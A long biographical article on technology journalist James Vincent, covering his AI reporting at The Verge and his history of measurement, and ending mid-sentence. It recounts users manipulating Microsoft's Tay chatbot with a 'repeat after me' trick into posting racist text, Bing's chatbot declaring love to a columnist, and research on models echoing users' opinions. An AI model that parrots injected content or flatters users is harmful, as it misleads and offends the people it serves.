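# James Vincent: technology journalist, AI reporter at The Verge and author of "Beyond Measure"

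## Career: The Independent, The Verge and freelance writing

James Vincent is a British journalist and author who writes about technology, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI) and robots. Until December 2023 he was on the staff of The Verge, an American technology news site, where he mainly covered AI. He has since worked freelance, mostly writing long essays, including some about chatbots and some about humanoid robots. His book *Beyond Measure* (2022) is a history of metrology, the science of measurement.

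Vincent covered AI as it moved from research laboratories into products that ordinary people use every day. In early 2014, a national newspaper could still mistake an AI company for a robotics company. By spring 2023, he was reporting on the launch of one company's phone app in Albania and Jamaica.

### Cambridge and The Independent

Vincent graduated from the University of Cambridge and was online science and technology editor at The Independent, a British national newspaper, before he joined The Verge. Both facts come from *Vincent departing The Verge after eight years* (Roush, 2023), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News that gives no dates for the Independent job.

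Vincent most likely wrote *London's bins are tracking your smartphone*, which The Independent published in August 2013. It is a fair example of what a technology desk covered before AI was a regular subject. The story, which Siraj Datoo had broken at Quartz, was about Renew, a start-up with 200 recycling bins on the streets of the City of London, the capital's financial district. Each bin cost £30,000 to build and install, and had an advertising screen and a wi-fi connection. Renew had begun to use some of the bins around Cheapside as sensors. A phone with its wi-fi switched on gives out a MAC address, a string of characters unique to that device. From the address and the signal, Renew's equipment could work out the phone's manufacturer, how near it was, how fast it was moving and how long it stayed. In one week the trial logged about four million detections from just over 530,000 devices.

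The article gave an example of how an advertiser might use this. A coffee chain that recognised a regular customer's phone heading for a rival could buy a few seconds of advertising on the next bin to remind its owner of a loyalty scheme. The article also covered the legal questions. Renew's chief executive, Kaveh Memari, argued that the company held no personal data because it did not know who anyone was. But European Union rules required websites to get consent before storing cookies, the small files used to track what visitors do, on their devices. Renew did not think a logged MAC address counted as a cookie, but its supplier had been advertising the tracking technology as "a cookie for the real world", which probably weakened Renew's case.

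The article's quotation from the EU directive left out a passage about gaining access to information already stored on a device, which comes closer to describing what the bins did than the passage about storing files. Memari's defence also had a weak point, because he conceded that the legal position gets "interesting" once somebody combines anonymous addresses with other data. Renew said it had no plans to do that, but it intended to sell the raw data to advertisers and leave the responsibility with them.

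The City of London Corporation, the district's local authority, told Renew to stop collecting data immediately and referred the matter to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator. The Next Web's *Rubbish news* (2013) reported that the trial was over by 12 August. Ten years later, at The Verge, Vincent wrote about AI companies that collected text from the open web and about websites that had begun to ask for compensation.

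The Independent also covered AI in these years. In January 2014 Google bought the London start-up DeepMind for a reported $400 million, its biggest European purchase up to then. The first version of The Independent's *Google buys London start-up DeepMind for £242m* described DeepMind as a robotics company, which the paper changed to "artificial intelligence company" thirty-five minutes later. The confusion was understandable, because Google had been buying robot makers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* counted the deal as Google's ninth "robotics-oriented acquisition" in little over a year. DeepMind described itself as building general-purpose learning algorithms, with first commercial uses in simulations, e-commerce and games, and did not mention robots.

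That May, The Independent ran a comment article by the physicist Stephen Hawking that began with the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas. Hawking warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". Payne (2014) shared the passage with readers of the robotics site Robohub in *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI*. The gravest form of this worry is extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. In 2014, newspaper readers would have met the idea mostly through films and eminent scientists, since there were hardly any products on sale that they could connect it with.

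### The Verge and the AI beat

Vincent moved to The Verge in late 2014 or in 2015. The site launched in 2011 and belongs to Vox Media. Penguin Random House describes it as devoted to "technology and society" in a short author biography, *James Vincent*; the site's own motto is that it covers technology "and how it makes us feel". It publishes news, product reviews, features, investigations, videos and podcasts. Its reporters write partly for readers deciding which phone to buy and partly for those interested in how phones affect them.

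In the first several years of the beat, AI reporters wrote largely about research demonstrations, forecasts and official plans. Afflictor's *James Vincent* collects openings and excerpts from a few of Vincent's Verge articles from 2016 and 2017, which are a good sample of this coverage. Very few readers could have tried any of the technology described. In one article, the Beverly Hills council has voted unanimously to develop driverless shuttles that residents would summon by phone, and the mayor says the technology is already "both feasible and safe". Another covers attempts to identify people with covered faces, including a University of Basel system that reconstructs a face in three dimensions from the part a camera can see. Little of this work was ready for commercial use. A third reports Vladimir Putin's remark to students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, to which Vincent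 added that the frontrunners were China and the United States.

The large language model changed that. Developers train this kind of AI system on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then usually train it further to follow instructions. Earlier models had interested researchers and programmers. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that used a large language model to converse in ordinary language. It had many millions of users within weeks. Chatbots were decades old by then, but today's usually run on large language models.

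By May and June of 2023, Vincent's beat included routine product news, as the short posts on his author page at The Verge, *James Vincent*, show. ChatGPT's iPhone app was available in eleven more countries a week after its American launch. BuzzFeed, which had just closed its newsroom, was offering a cooking chatbot called Botatouille. A technology site would run similar small items about any popular app, but in 2016 there had been no popular app of this kind to write about.

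Commercial success also made the reporting harder. For his Verge article "How much electricity does AI consume?", Vincent (2024) interviewed Sasha Luccioni, who studies the energy use of AI models at the AI company Hugging Face. She told him that only a few years earlier, firms like OpenAI would publish what hardware they had trained a model on and for how long. That openness made it possible to estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, took just under 1,300 megawatt-hours, about what 130 American homes use in a year. The companies had released nothing comparable for ChatGPT or GPT-4. Journalists could often find answers to technical questions in research papers in 2016, but by 2023 they were more likely to have to ask a press office. Microsoft answered Vincent's questions for the article with a general statement, and OpenAI and Meta did not reply.

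Vincent's later work also uses two other terms from the AI reporting of these years, anthropomorphism and AI hype. Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that may not have them. People easily do this with chatbots, partly because the replies are fluent and most chatbots refer to themselves as "I". AI hype means claims about what AI does or will soon do that go beyond the evidence, often made to attract money or attention. Hype can worry the people who profit from it. Early in 2023, in a post on his Verge author page, *James Vincent*, he relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had asked its employees not to boast about ChatGPT's success. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, feared a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations for whatever came next.

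Some critics trace the hype back to the name of the field. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use, in the grant proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. On her account, John McCarthy, who coined the term, and the three colleagues who wrote the proposal with him needed a single name for an assortment of problems. They wanted one that would appeal to a funder and distinguish their work from cybernetics, the neighbouring field around the mathematician Norbert Wiener. She may well be right about the motive, but that doesn't settle whether the label fits, since researchers can pick a name to please a funder and still do the work it describes.

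Vincent seems to have had some sympathy with the complaint. In mid-2023 he passed on a line from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom he considered one of the most perceptive voices on AI, that artificial intelligence was "a poor choice of words in 1954". He added that the workshop took place in 1956.

### His job title and length of service

Sources differ on Vincent's title at The Verge. The Verge lists him as a former senior reporter. Science Friday, an American radio programme and podcast that had him as a guest after he left, introduces him as "a former senior editor at The Verge", where he specialised in AI.

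The evidence for "senior reporter" is much stronger. *James Vincent*, a biography from his literary agency, United Agents, already used that title before *Beyond Measure* came out and gave his subjects as artificial intelligence and robotics. An interviewer used it again in The Christian Science Monitor's *Measuring up* in February 2023, and Roush used it in the departure notice of 21 December 2023. If Vincent had been promoted in between, both Roush and The Verge itself would have had to miss it. He may have edited other people's work at some stage, which the later biography could reflect, but nothing from his time at the site supports the title it gives him.

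Roush gives Vincent's time at The Verge as eight years in the headline and nine in the first sentence. Counting back from December 2023, nine full years would put Vincent's start around the end of 2014, and eight around the end of 2015. Both numbers are defensible if he joined early in 2015, because he would have completed eight years and most of a ninth. Roush gives no starting date, so "between eight and nine years" is about as exact as one can be.

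He may have stopped writing regularly for The Verge some time before the announcement. The site's feed of his articles has nothing between a long report on AI and the web, published on 26 June 2023, and the electricity article of 16 February 2024, which appeared after he had left. In April 2024 The Verge announced that Kylie Robison was joining as senior AI reporter to lead its AI coverage.

### Freelance work

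Vincent wrote for other publications well before he gave up his staff job. While he was still at The Verge, United Agents listed the Financial Times, Wired and the New Statesman, a British political and cultural weekly, among his outlets. Roush's notice adds the London Review of Books, a fortnightly that publishes long essays, often prompted by new books. These biographies don't date the articles, which can only be placed before the end of 2023.

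The record is better after that, mostly because the London Review of Books gives dates for three of the five pieces on his contributor page, *James Vincent*.

| Date | Outlet | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2024 | The Verge | How much electricity does AI consume? | Energy use of AI models |
| 22 February 2024 | London Review of Books | Its Rolling Furious Eyes | Automata, the mechanical ancestors of robots |
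| 10 October 2024 | London Review of Books | Horny Robot Baby Voice | AI chatbots |
| 14 August 2025 | London Review of Books | Where the Power Is | Phosphorus |

The page lists pieces from newest to oldest, which gives rough dates for the two undated ones. One begins with a man Vincent met at a party who navigated London with a compass fixed to his bicycle, and it is listed between the chatbot essay and the one on phosphorus. The other compares a modern phone with the computer Nasa used for the Moon landings. It is listed below the automata essay, so he probably wrote it while still employed at The Verge.

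He has also written for the American monthly Harper's Magazine. Only part of his freelance work is about AI. The phosphorus essay is about a chemical element and its place in living things, and the piece that opens with a compass on a pair of handlebars is closer to his book than to his reporting for The Verge. His broadcast appearances, though, tend to be about robots. He appeared on Science Friday in a segment about the reality behind the hype over humanoid robots. In February 2026 he discussed them with the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx in *What's Driving the Push for Humanoid Robots*, a podcast episode that the American magazine The Nation carried. They talked about why companies want an all-purpose robot, how close anyone is to building one, and how it would affect society.

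## What he reported and argued about AI at The Verge

Vincent mostly wrote news for The Verge, but he gave his own opinions in a few essays and in the last paragraphs of some reports. He thought that AI products often fell short of what companies promised, that people were too quick to attribute minds to systems that wrote fluently, and that cheap machine-written text could damage the web. He mainly reported other people's views on the risk of human extinction from AI.

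### Failures and inflated claims

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that the company said would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and in less than a day it was posting similar ones. For his Verge article *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), Vincent searched through Tay's tweets, which numbered more than 96,000. Many of the nastiest were copies, because Tay would repeat what users wrote if they told it to "repeat after me". Others were harder to explain. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. In the same fifteen-hour period, it called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism.

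The German broadcaster DW reported that Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". That explanation fits the copied tweets much better than the unprompted ones. Vincent concluded that even big companies forget to take any preventive measures. This was a little unfair, since he had just quoted Microsoft's claim that it had filtered the data used to build Tay. Microsoft's obvious lapse came after the launch, when it let Tay take in whatever strangers typed.

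In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that Google Photos was labelling pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised and promised to fix the problem. Vincent described the fix in *Google 'fixed' its racist algorithm by removing gorillas from its image-labeling tech* (2018), citing a test by Wired. The magazine had uploaded tens of thousands of pictures of primates, and the app recognised baboons, gibbons and marmosets but not gorillas or chimpanzees. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was still blocking the labels "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey".

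Vincent could not tell whether Google was unable to solve the problem, unwilling to pay for a solution or just very cautious. But he reported that Google still offered the same labels in Cloud Vision, an image-recognition service it sold to other companies, so its software could presumably recognise a gorilla. Google could not be sure, however, that the software would never apply the label to a person. Google Photos still couldn't find gorillas five years later, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

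In 2019 he wrote about a study by MMC Ventures, a London investment firm. Information Age's *40% of Europe's artificial intelligence start-ups found to lack AI* explained that MMC used public information and interviews with executives to examine 2,830 European companies in 13 countries that were labelled "AI start-up". In about 40 per cent of them, MMC found no evidence that AI was material to the business. The exact share is uncertain, because Slashdot's *40% of 'AI Startups' in Europe Don't Actually Use AI, Claims Report* put the number that did fit the label at 1,580, which would leave 44 per cent that did not. The headlines claiming that these firms used no AI also went further than the study, since a company can use AI without leaving evidence that an investor would find.

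Vincent noted that outside analysts had often applied the AI label, and that MMC had not established how many companies were actively misleading anyone. The companies did have a reason not to correct it, because start-ups that claimed to work in AI attracted between 15 and 50 per cent more funding. He was also careful in mid-2023 with a Forbes investigation of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Forbes depicted a shaky business whose founder exaggerated his achievements, and the founder published a response. Vincent wondered whether a missed payroll was a sign of incompetence or fairly normal for a young company growing fast.

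### The AI mirror test

In February 2023 Microsoft began letting people try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, could become very strange in long conversations. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, the New York Times columnist Roose (2023) reported that it had declared its love for him. He had named the new Bing his favourite search engine a week before. Ben Thompson (2023), who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, got it to show a similar personality and decided that people checking its facts were missing the point. Vincent (2023) responded to both on 17 February in *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing*.

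The title comes from an experiment in which a researcher puts an animal in front of a mirror to see whether it recognises itself or takes the reflection for another animal. Vincent compares the chatbot to the mirror and human writing to the reflection. Companies train chatbots on blogs, forum threads, film reviews and science fiction, and the chatbots then produce similar text. He argues that because people have written so many stories about machines that become conscious, a chatbot will sometimes sound like one of those machines. A user who then believes it is a new form of life fails the test in the same way as an animal that takes its reflection for another animal.

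Vincent also explained why clever people fail it. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot with a small stock of phrases, and was startled by how quickly ordinary people formed delusions about it. Modern chatbots are far more fluent, and they follow the user's lead. Microsoft had warned that Bing tended to reply in the tone people used with it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's stated opinions back to them. So if a user looks for a hidden personality in a chatbot, it will probably produce one.

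In the version that The Verge published, Vincent argued that treating chatbots as even partly sentient, meaning able to feel or experience things, gives them an authority over people's emotions and beliefs that they have not earned, since they make things up. But he admitted that he had reacted in much the same way as Roose and Thompson, and he acknowledged that AI systems might be more powerful than anyone yet knew, an idea he called "capability overhang".

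Part of the essay argues against a claim that Roose and Thompson had not made. Both had written that Sydney was not sentient. Vincent quoted them saying so, but he thought the rest of their articles showed a wish to believe otherwise. That may be a fair reading of their tone, but it is a criticism of how they wrote, and a person can find a conversation unsettling without being mistaken about what they are talking to.

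He was also surer of his conclusion than his argument allowed. He wrote, correctly, that mimicking speech does not make a computer sentient, but his later claim that we know "for certain" that chatbots are not sentient needs more support. If a program would talk about its feelings whether or not it had any, its talk is not evidence either way. Dorf on Law's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal* (2023) was more cautious about the same conversations. It argued that Bing was very probably just a good mimic, but that a future AI could be sentient and would then deserve at least the moral consideration that sentient animals deserve.

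The word "autocomplete" is a separate problem because it describes the prediction task that developers train a language model to do, but not how the model does it. Some text is very hard to predict without working something out. For example, a system that can do a calculation can predict its last line much more easily than one that can't. The word also leaves out the later training in following instructions.

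By 2026 there was strong evidence against treating the word as a limit on what these systems could do. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), published by Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's model. Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude did much of the work, which nobody had managed in more than 150 years, and there was no existing written proof for it to reflect. Vincent's essay was about the chatbots of February 2023, and his remark about capability overhang left room for surprises, but his closing advice not to mistake our own intelligence for a machine's has aged less well.

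None of this settles whether Claude or any other system has experiences, because mathematical ability is a poor guide to that. A pocket calculator is better than nearly everyone at long division and presumably feels nothing, while a mouse can suffer without being able to count very far. Someone can accept everything that AI has done in mathematics and still agree with Vincent that AI systems have no experiences.

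Journalists have continued to argue about how sceptical to be of AI. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the technology journalist Casey Newton has argued that sceptics play down AI's capabilities at their own risk, while the critic Max Read wants reporters to be precise about what they mean. Newton's criticism would apply more to Vincent's use of the word "autocomplete" than to his whole essay, because he also wrote there that chatbots were undeniably good at imitating human writing and getting better.

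### Machine-written text and the web

In January 2023 Vincent and his colleague Mia Sato investigated the technology news site CNET for The Verge. CNET had published more than 70 AI-written articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to click around to learn that AI was involved. Sato and Vincent explained that CNET's owner, Red Ventures, earned a commission when a reader took out a credit card through one of its links, around $250 a card by industry estimates. An article only had to rank well on Google to make money, and AI made articles cheaper to produce. Some staff could not tell which stories their colleagues had written. One former employee said that people at CNET were more afraid of Red Ventures and its layoffs than of AI. The Verge later reported that CNET had corrected more than half of the AI articles.

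Two months later, Vincent's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) traced a false report that Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard, to a joke on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Bard cited the joke as evidence of its own closure, someone tweeted Bard's answer, a news article discussed the tweet, and Bing's chatbot cited the article. Bing had corrected its answer by the time Vincent finished writing. He noted that this could mean the systems were fixable, or that they changed so easily that nobody could report their mistakes reliably.

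That June he used these cases to make a general argument in *AI is killing the old web* (Vincent, 2023), starting from the economics of websites. Individuals once made their own pages. Platforms then attracted them and made money from the enormous amount they wrote. AI companies collect that writing to train models, which produce similar text in any quantity at very little cost. The new text competes for attention with the people and sites it came from. If those sites lose their visitors, they may close or start charging, which would leave less human writing for everyone, including AI companies.

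Google worried him most because so many websites get their readers from its search engine, and it was testing AI summaries that appeared above the links. He admitted that his other examples were less clear-cut. Reddit had raised its charges for access to its data partly in response to AI companies, but it also wanted more revenue before going public. At Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, volunteer moderators had banned ChatGPT's answers because so many looked right but were wrong. Management had since weakened the ban, and the moderators were on strike.

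To see what this sort of error looks like, Vincent showed a moderator of Reddit's hiking forum a report on waterproof shoes that somebody had produced with AutoGPT, a program that uses OpenAI's models to carry out tasks. The moderator found that it contained mistakes, didn't mention fabrics or the difference between men's and women's shoes, and tended to favour brands with a bigger presence online. The example shows why AI text is hard to check, since Vincent had to find someone who knew the subject, though one person's review of one report can't establish how often such text is wrong.

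He also included arguments for the other side. The web had itself replaced printed encyclopedias, and he preferred Wikipedia to Britannica. Better citations and more human checking could improve AI text, and bad search results might even lead readers to sources worth paying for.

Researchers have since measured how much of the web AI writes. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles through AI-detection software. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the text in 35.9 per cent of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and in 48 per cent within two, but that the share has stayed at around half since early 2025. The share is lower for web pages in general. Pew Research Center (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 9 per cent of a sample that included many pages older than ChatGPT.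 Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35 per cent, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* (2026). Developments Today's *The internet's AI flood is now measurable* reports that researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive found that AI wrote or helped to write about 35 per cent of new websites.

All these figures depend on AI detectors, and people now mix their own writing with AI text in ways that are hard to classify as one or the other. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) suggests that Graphite's figure of a half may be too low for that reason. Either way, Vincent was right about the quantity of AI writing. It is much less clear that it has buried human writing, because Graphite also found that AI articles mostly don't appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers.

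His worry about search seems to have held up better. The Week's *Is AI killing the internet?* quotes Prashanth Chandrasekar, the chief executive of Stack Overflow, as saying that AI is "choking off traffic to most content sites". Two years after Vincent's essay, in The Economist's *Artificial Intelligence is killing the web. Can anything save it?*, the head of Cloudflare, which provides security for about a fifth of the web, described worried calls from media executives. These executives have businesses to protect, and their complaints about lost visitors don't show whether what people read online has become less accurate, which was the other half of his claim.

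### Extinction risk and forecasts of AGI

Vincent's reports on extinction risk contain much less of his own opinion. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. His report, *Elon Musk and top AI researchers call for pause*, listed prominent signatories and warned that some of the names might be jokes. He judged that the letter was unlikely to affect AI research, but that it was a sign of growing opposition to companies that shipped products first and fixed them later. He was right that the companies would carry on, but he didn't say whether he thought they should have stopped.

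Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement that put extinction risk from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yann LeCun. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) referred to a "historic coalition". In his report, *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'*, Vincent noted that LeCun had not signed and predicted that the warning would divide experts.

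In Vincent's summary of the dispute, people who feared extinction pointed to the rapid improvement of language models and expected that advanced systems might become impossible to control. Sceptics noted that AI still could not drive a car reliably after years of work and billions of dollars, and questioned why it would match everything else that people do. Both camps agreed that AI already caused harm through surveillance, faulty predictive policing and misinformation. Vincent called the details of the debate "often interminable", which suggests some impatience with it but does not show which side he favoured.

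The argument from cars is now much weaker. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), although the company had paused its driverless trips on freeways. The argument also assumed that a machine that fails at something most adults can do will fail at harder things too, but AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while driverless cars still had trouble with freeway roadworks.

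His interview with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, is the most useful of these pieces because Sutskever explained why the company had become more secretive. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 the day before and disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Vincent asked why a company founded on openness had changed its mind. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever replied. He argued that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, giving it away made no sense. But he also said that competition was, at the time, a stronger reason for secrecy than safety, and he told Fortune (2023) the same.

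When Vincent pressed him on copyright, Sutskever said that training data was a form of technology and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the size of the model. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether the data was free of pirated material. The critics in the article had practical reasons for wanting to know what was in the data. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that had never trained in snow, and said that nobody could tell where the model was safe to use without knowing about such gaps. Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy at a British think tank, thought that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but that companies should not be making such decisions alone. Sutskever agreed that outside study of the models would help people learn about them.

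Vincent's article *This is when AI's top researchers think artificial general intelligence will be achieved* (2018) reported predictions from Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence*, published the same year. Ford interviewed 23 leading figures in AI and asked each for the year by which there would be at least a 50 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human being. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. The futurist Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. Vincent concluded that AGI was "a comfortable distance away".

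Ford himself called it a "very informal survey" in the chapter that his publisher, Packt (2018), has put online. Vincent's report for The Verge also gave reasons for doubt. Ford told him that earlier surveys had tended to give dates only about 30 years away. Interviewee Stuart Russell recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms, and that Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Most of Ford's interviewees considered extinction a very distant problem. Barbara Grosz of Harvard called the ethics of AGI mostly "a distraction" from the systems already in use, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom ranked AI above climate change as a threat to human existence.

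Larger surveys have produced earlier dates. AI Impacts, which collects such forecasts, lists a 2022 survey of 461 researchers with a median of 2060 for human-level AI, and one of 1,714 researchers a year later with a median of 2047. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical job. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert answer of 2050. That answer assumed it would happen this century, which rules out a date like Brooks's. The institute also collected its answers before the autumn's results in mathematics. After those results, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

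These forecasters were not all predicting the same thing, and nobody yet knows who is right. But Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks much less eccentric than it did in 2018, and few people who follow the subject would now call the distance comfortable, as Vincent did.

### Use of his reporting by others

Researchers, teachers and other journalists have used these articles. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, holds copies of his pieces on Tay and on the chatbots that cited each other. The software developer Willison (2023) quoted the chatbot story on his blog, and Harrison Dupré, in *Bing Bong The Internet is Dead*, followed it up for the technology site Futurism. News Literacy Matters, a City University of New York website, uses the story as teaching material and credits Vincent with asking Bing the question about Bard. Windows Central's *Google Bard and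 Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake* (2023), by a journalist whom the chatbots had drawn into the confusion, names Vincent's colleague Tom Warren as the person who asked, so Vincent may only have written the story.

Talking Biz News summarised the CNET investigation for business journalists in *The battle inside tech news site CNET*, and Vincent discussed it on the podcast Ten Thousand Posts. Three days after the essay on the old web came out, the sociologist Carrigan (2023) called it "extremely important" in *The old web is dying, while the new web struggles to be*. Carrigan connected it with a change he had been following himself, the arrival of generative AI just as social media companies were ending what amounted to a free trial and starting to charge.

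## "Beyond Measure": his history of measurement

Vincent's first book, *Beyond Measure: The Hidden History of Measurement*, came out in Britain in June 2022 and in the United States that November, while he was still a reporter at The Verge. He argues that people choose units of measurement, and that whoever chooses them gains power over other people as well as knowledge of the world. *The Surprisingly Imprecise History of Measurement*, Undark's review of the book, quotes his description of measurement as "a practice invented and imposed by humanity".

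The book grew out of Vincent's reporting on the kilogram. In 2018 scientists were about to replace the metal cylinder that defined it, and Vincent told The Christian Science Monitor that his interest began when he learned the cylinder existed. It had never occurred to him that something so basic was invented and needed maintenance, so he volunteered to go to France for the decision. Dexter writes in a review for the site Shiny New Books that Vincent was covering a change from a metal metre to one based on the speed of light. That appears to be a mistake, because scientists had tied the metre to the speed of light in 1983, and Vincent's 2018 reports are about the kilogram.

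### From the Nile to the metre

One of Vincent's first examples is the nilometer, a giant ruler that the ancient Egyptians carved into the riverbank or built as a column to measure the Nile's annual flood. He went to see one in Cairo. The unit was the cubit, the distance from the elbow to the fingertip. A few cubits of water could separate a good harvest from a famine, so after a low flood the state put extra grain aside. Many nilometers stood in temples, where the officials who consulted them were also priests. In his summary of *Beyond Measure*, Vincent points out that the Egyptians thought the flood was divine, so they used the same reading to forecast the harvest and to judge a god's mood.

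Many old units came from people's bodies or their work. An acre was the land that a team of oxen could plough in a day. The Irish collop was the land needed to graze one cow, so it was much smaller on rich pasture than on bare hillside. Vincent likes such units because they showed how much work a field needed or how many cows it could feed, which square metres don't. But they were not much use to a stranger, and there were far too many. By one estimate, France had more than 1,000 units before the Revolution, with over 250,000 local variants.

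The revolutionaries replaced these with the metric system. They defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and the kilogram as the mass of a cube of water with sides a tenth of a metre long. Standards based on the Earth belonged to no king, and in theory any country could repeat the measurements. But surveying part of one meridian took seven years, and people went back to relying on metal standards. The system still spread to almost every country. Even the United States has defined its pounds and feet by metric standards since 1893.

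Later chapters cover land surveys, statistics and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps jars of carefully analysed peanut butter so that manufacturers can check their own products against it. Vincent ends with the "quantified self", a movement whose members hope to understand themselves by recording their sleep, steps, calories and other data. In their online forums he found someone who had looked for a correlation between anxiety and burping.

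### The first thermometers

The chapter on temperature is about a circular problem. To mark a scale on a thermometer, its maker needed something that was always the same temperature, such as boiling water. But to check that boiling water was always the same temperature, they needed a reliable thermometer.

Vincent writes that people learned to measure temperature in stages. They began with their own sense of hot and cold, then built thermoscopes, tubes without numbers in which a liquid rose and fell with the temperature. At first these only confirmed what everyone knew, such as that summer is warmer than spring. That agreement gave people reason to trust them where the senses were less reliable. The Venetian mathematician Giovanni Francesco Sagredo, a friend of Galileo, found that winter air was often colder than snow, and that snow mixed with salt was colder still.

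A thermoscope can show that two things are equally hot, because its liquid stops at the same place, but it cannot measure how much hotter one thing is than another. Showing equality is enough to test a possible fixed point. If several instruments return to the same mark every time someone puts them in melting ice, the temperature of melting ice is probably steady. Makers could then put numbers on their instruments and compare results with people elsewhere. The better thermometers that followed revealed small variations in the fixed points themselves, which led to better fixed points.

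Boiling water turned out to be a poor fixed point for thermometers. Its temperature depends on the air pressure, the purity of the water and even the vessel, and it was not obvious when boiling began. In the 1750s one British instrument maker marked two points on a scale, one where water starts to boil and another where it boils "vehemently". In 1776 the Royal Society set up a group to settle the matter. One member, the Swiss meteorologist Jean-André de Luc, spent four weeks shaking water by hand to remove the dissolved gas, even while he ate, read and went for walks. He could then heat the water above 100°C without it boiling. Scientists eventually used the steam instead, because it was more reliable.

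This history illustrates Vincent's thesis well, but it also shows the limits of that thesis. People chose to divide the scale into a hundred degrees and could have chosen eighty, but they could only discover by experiment that steam holds a steadier temperature than the water under it.

Water was part of the official definition of temperature until 2019. The standard was its triple point, the temperature at which ice, liquid and vapour exist together, but even this varied slightly with impurities in the sample. The vote that Vincent went to France to report on redefined the kilogram and replaced the triple point with a fixed value for the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to energy.

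### The redefinition of the kilogram

From 1889, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a single egg-sized platinum-iridium cylinder known as Le Grand K. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures kept it at Sèvres, outside Paris, in a safe inside a vault that needed three keys held by three officials, according to Undark's *Revamping the Kilogram for the Quantum Age* (2019). Countries calibrated their own standards against copies of the cylinder, and those standards were used in turn to calibrate shop scales and laboratory balances.

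Because the cylinder defined the kilogram, it weighed exactly one kilogram whatever happened to it. If it lost metal, everything else in the world officially became heavier. Over about a century, its official copies gained an average of around 50 micrograms relative to it. Vincent's feature *The kilogram is dead; long live the kilogram* (2018) mostly describes this as the original losing weight, by about as much as an eyelash. NIST more carefully says that the copies may have gained mass or the original may have lost it, and thinks both probably happened. Nobody could be sure, because there was no higher standard to weigh them against.

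The difference is only 50 parts in a billion, and Vincent reported that metrologists regarded it as more of an embarrassment than a danger. A more practical problem was that handling the cylinder might damage it, so the Bureau rarely took it out. When it did in 2014, for the first time in over twenty years, it found that the working standards it used to calibrate other countries' weights were off by 35 micrograms.

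On 16 November 2018, at Versailles, member states' delegates to the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM, its French initials) voted unanimously to redefine the kilogram. The resolution, CGPM (2018), fixed the Planck constant at exactly 6.62607015 × 10^-34 joule seconds from 20 May 2019. This constant relates the energy of a particle of light to its frequency. Vincent's report on the vote, *Scientists say goodbye to physical definition of the kilogram* (2018), wrongly describes the constant as the smallest possible amount of energy, since its unit is energy multiplied by time.

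That unit is the reason the definition works. A joule second is the same as a kilogram metre squared per second. Scientists had already defined the second by the frequency of radiation from caesium atoms, and the metre by how far light travels in a fraction of a second. Once they fix the number for h as well, the kilogram is the only thing left to determine:

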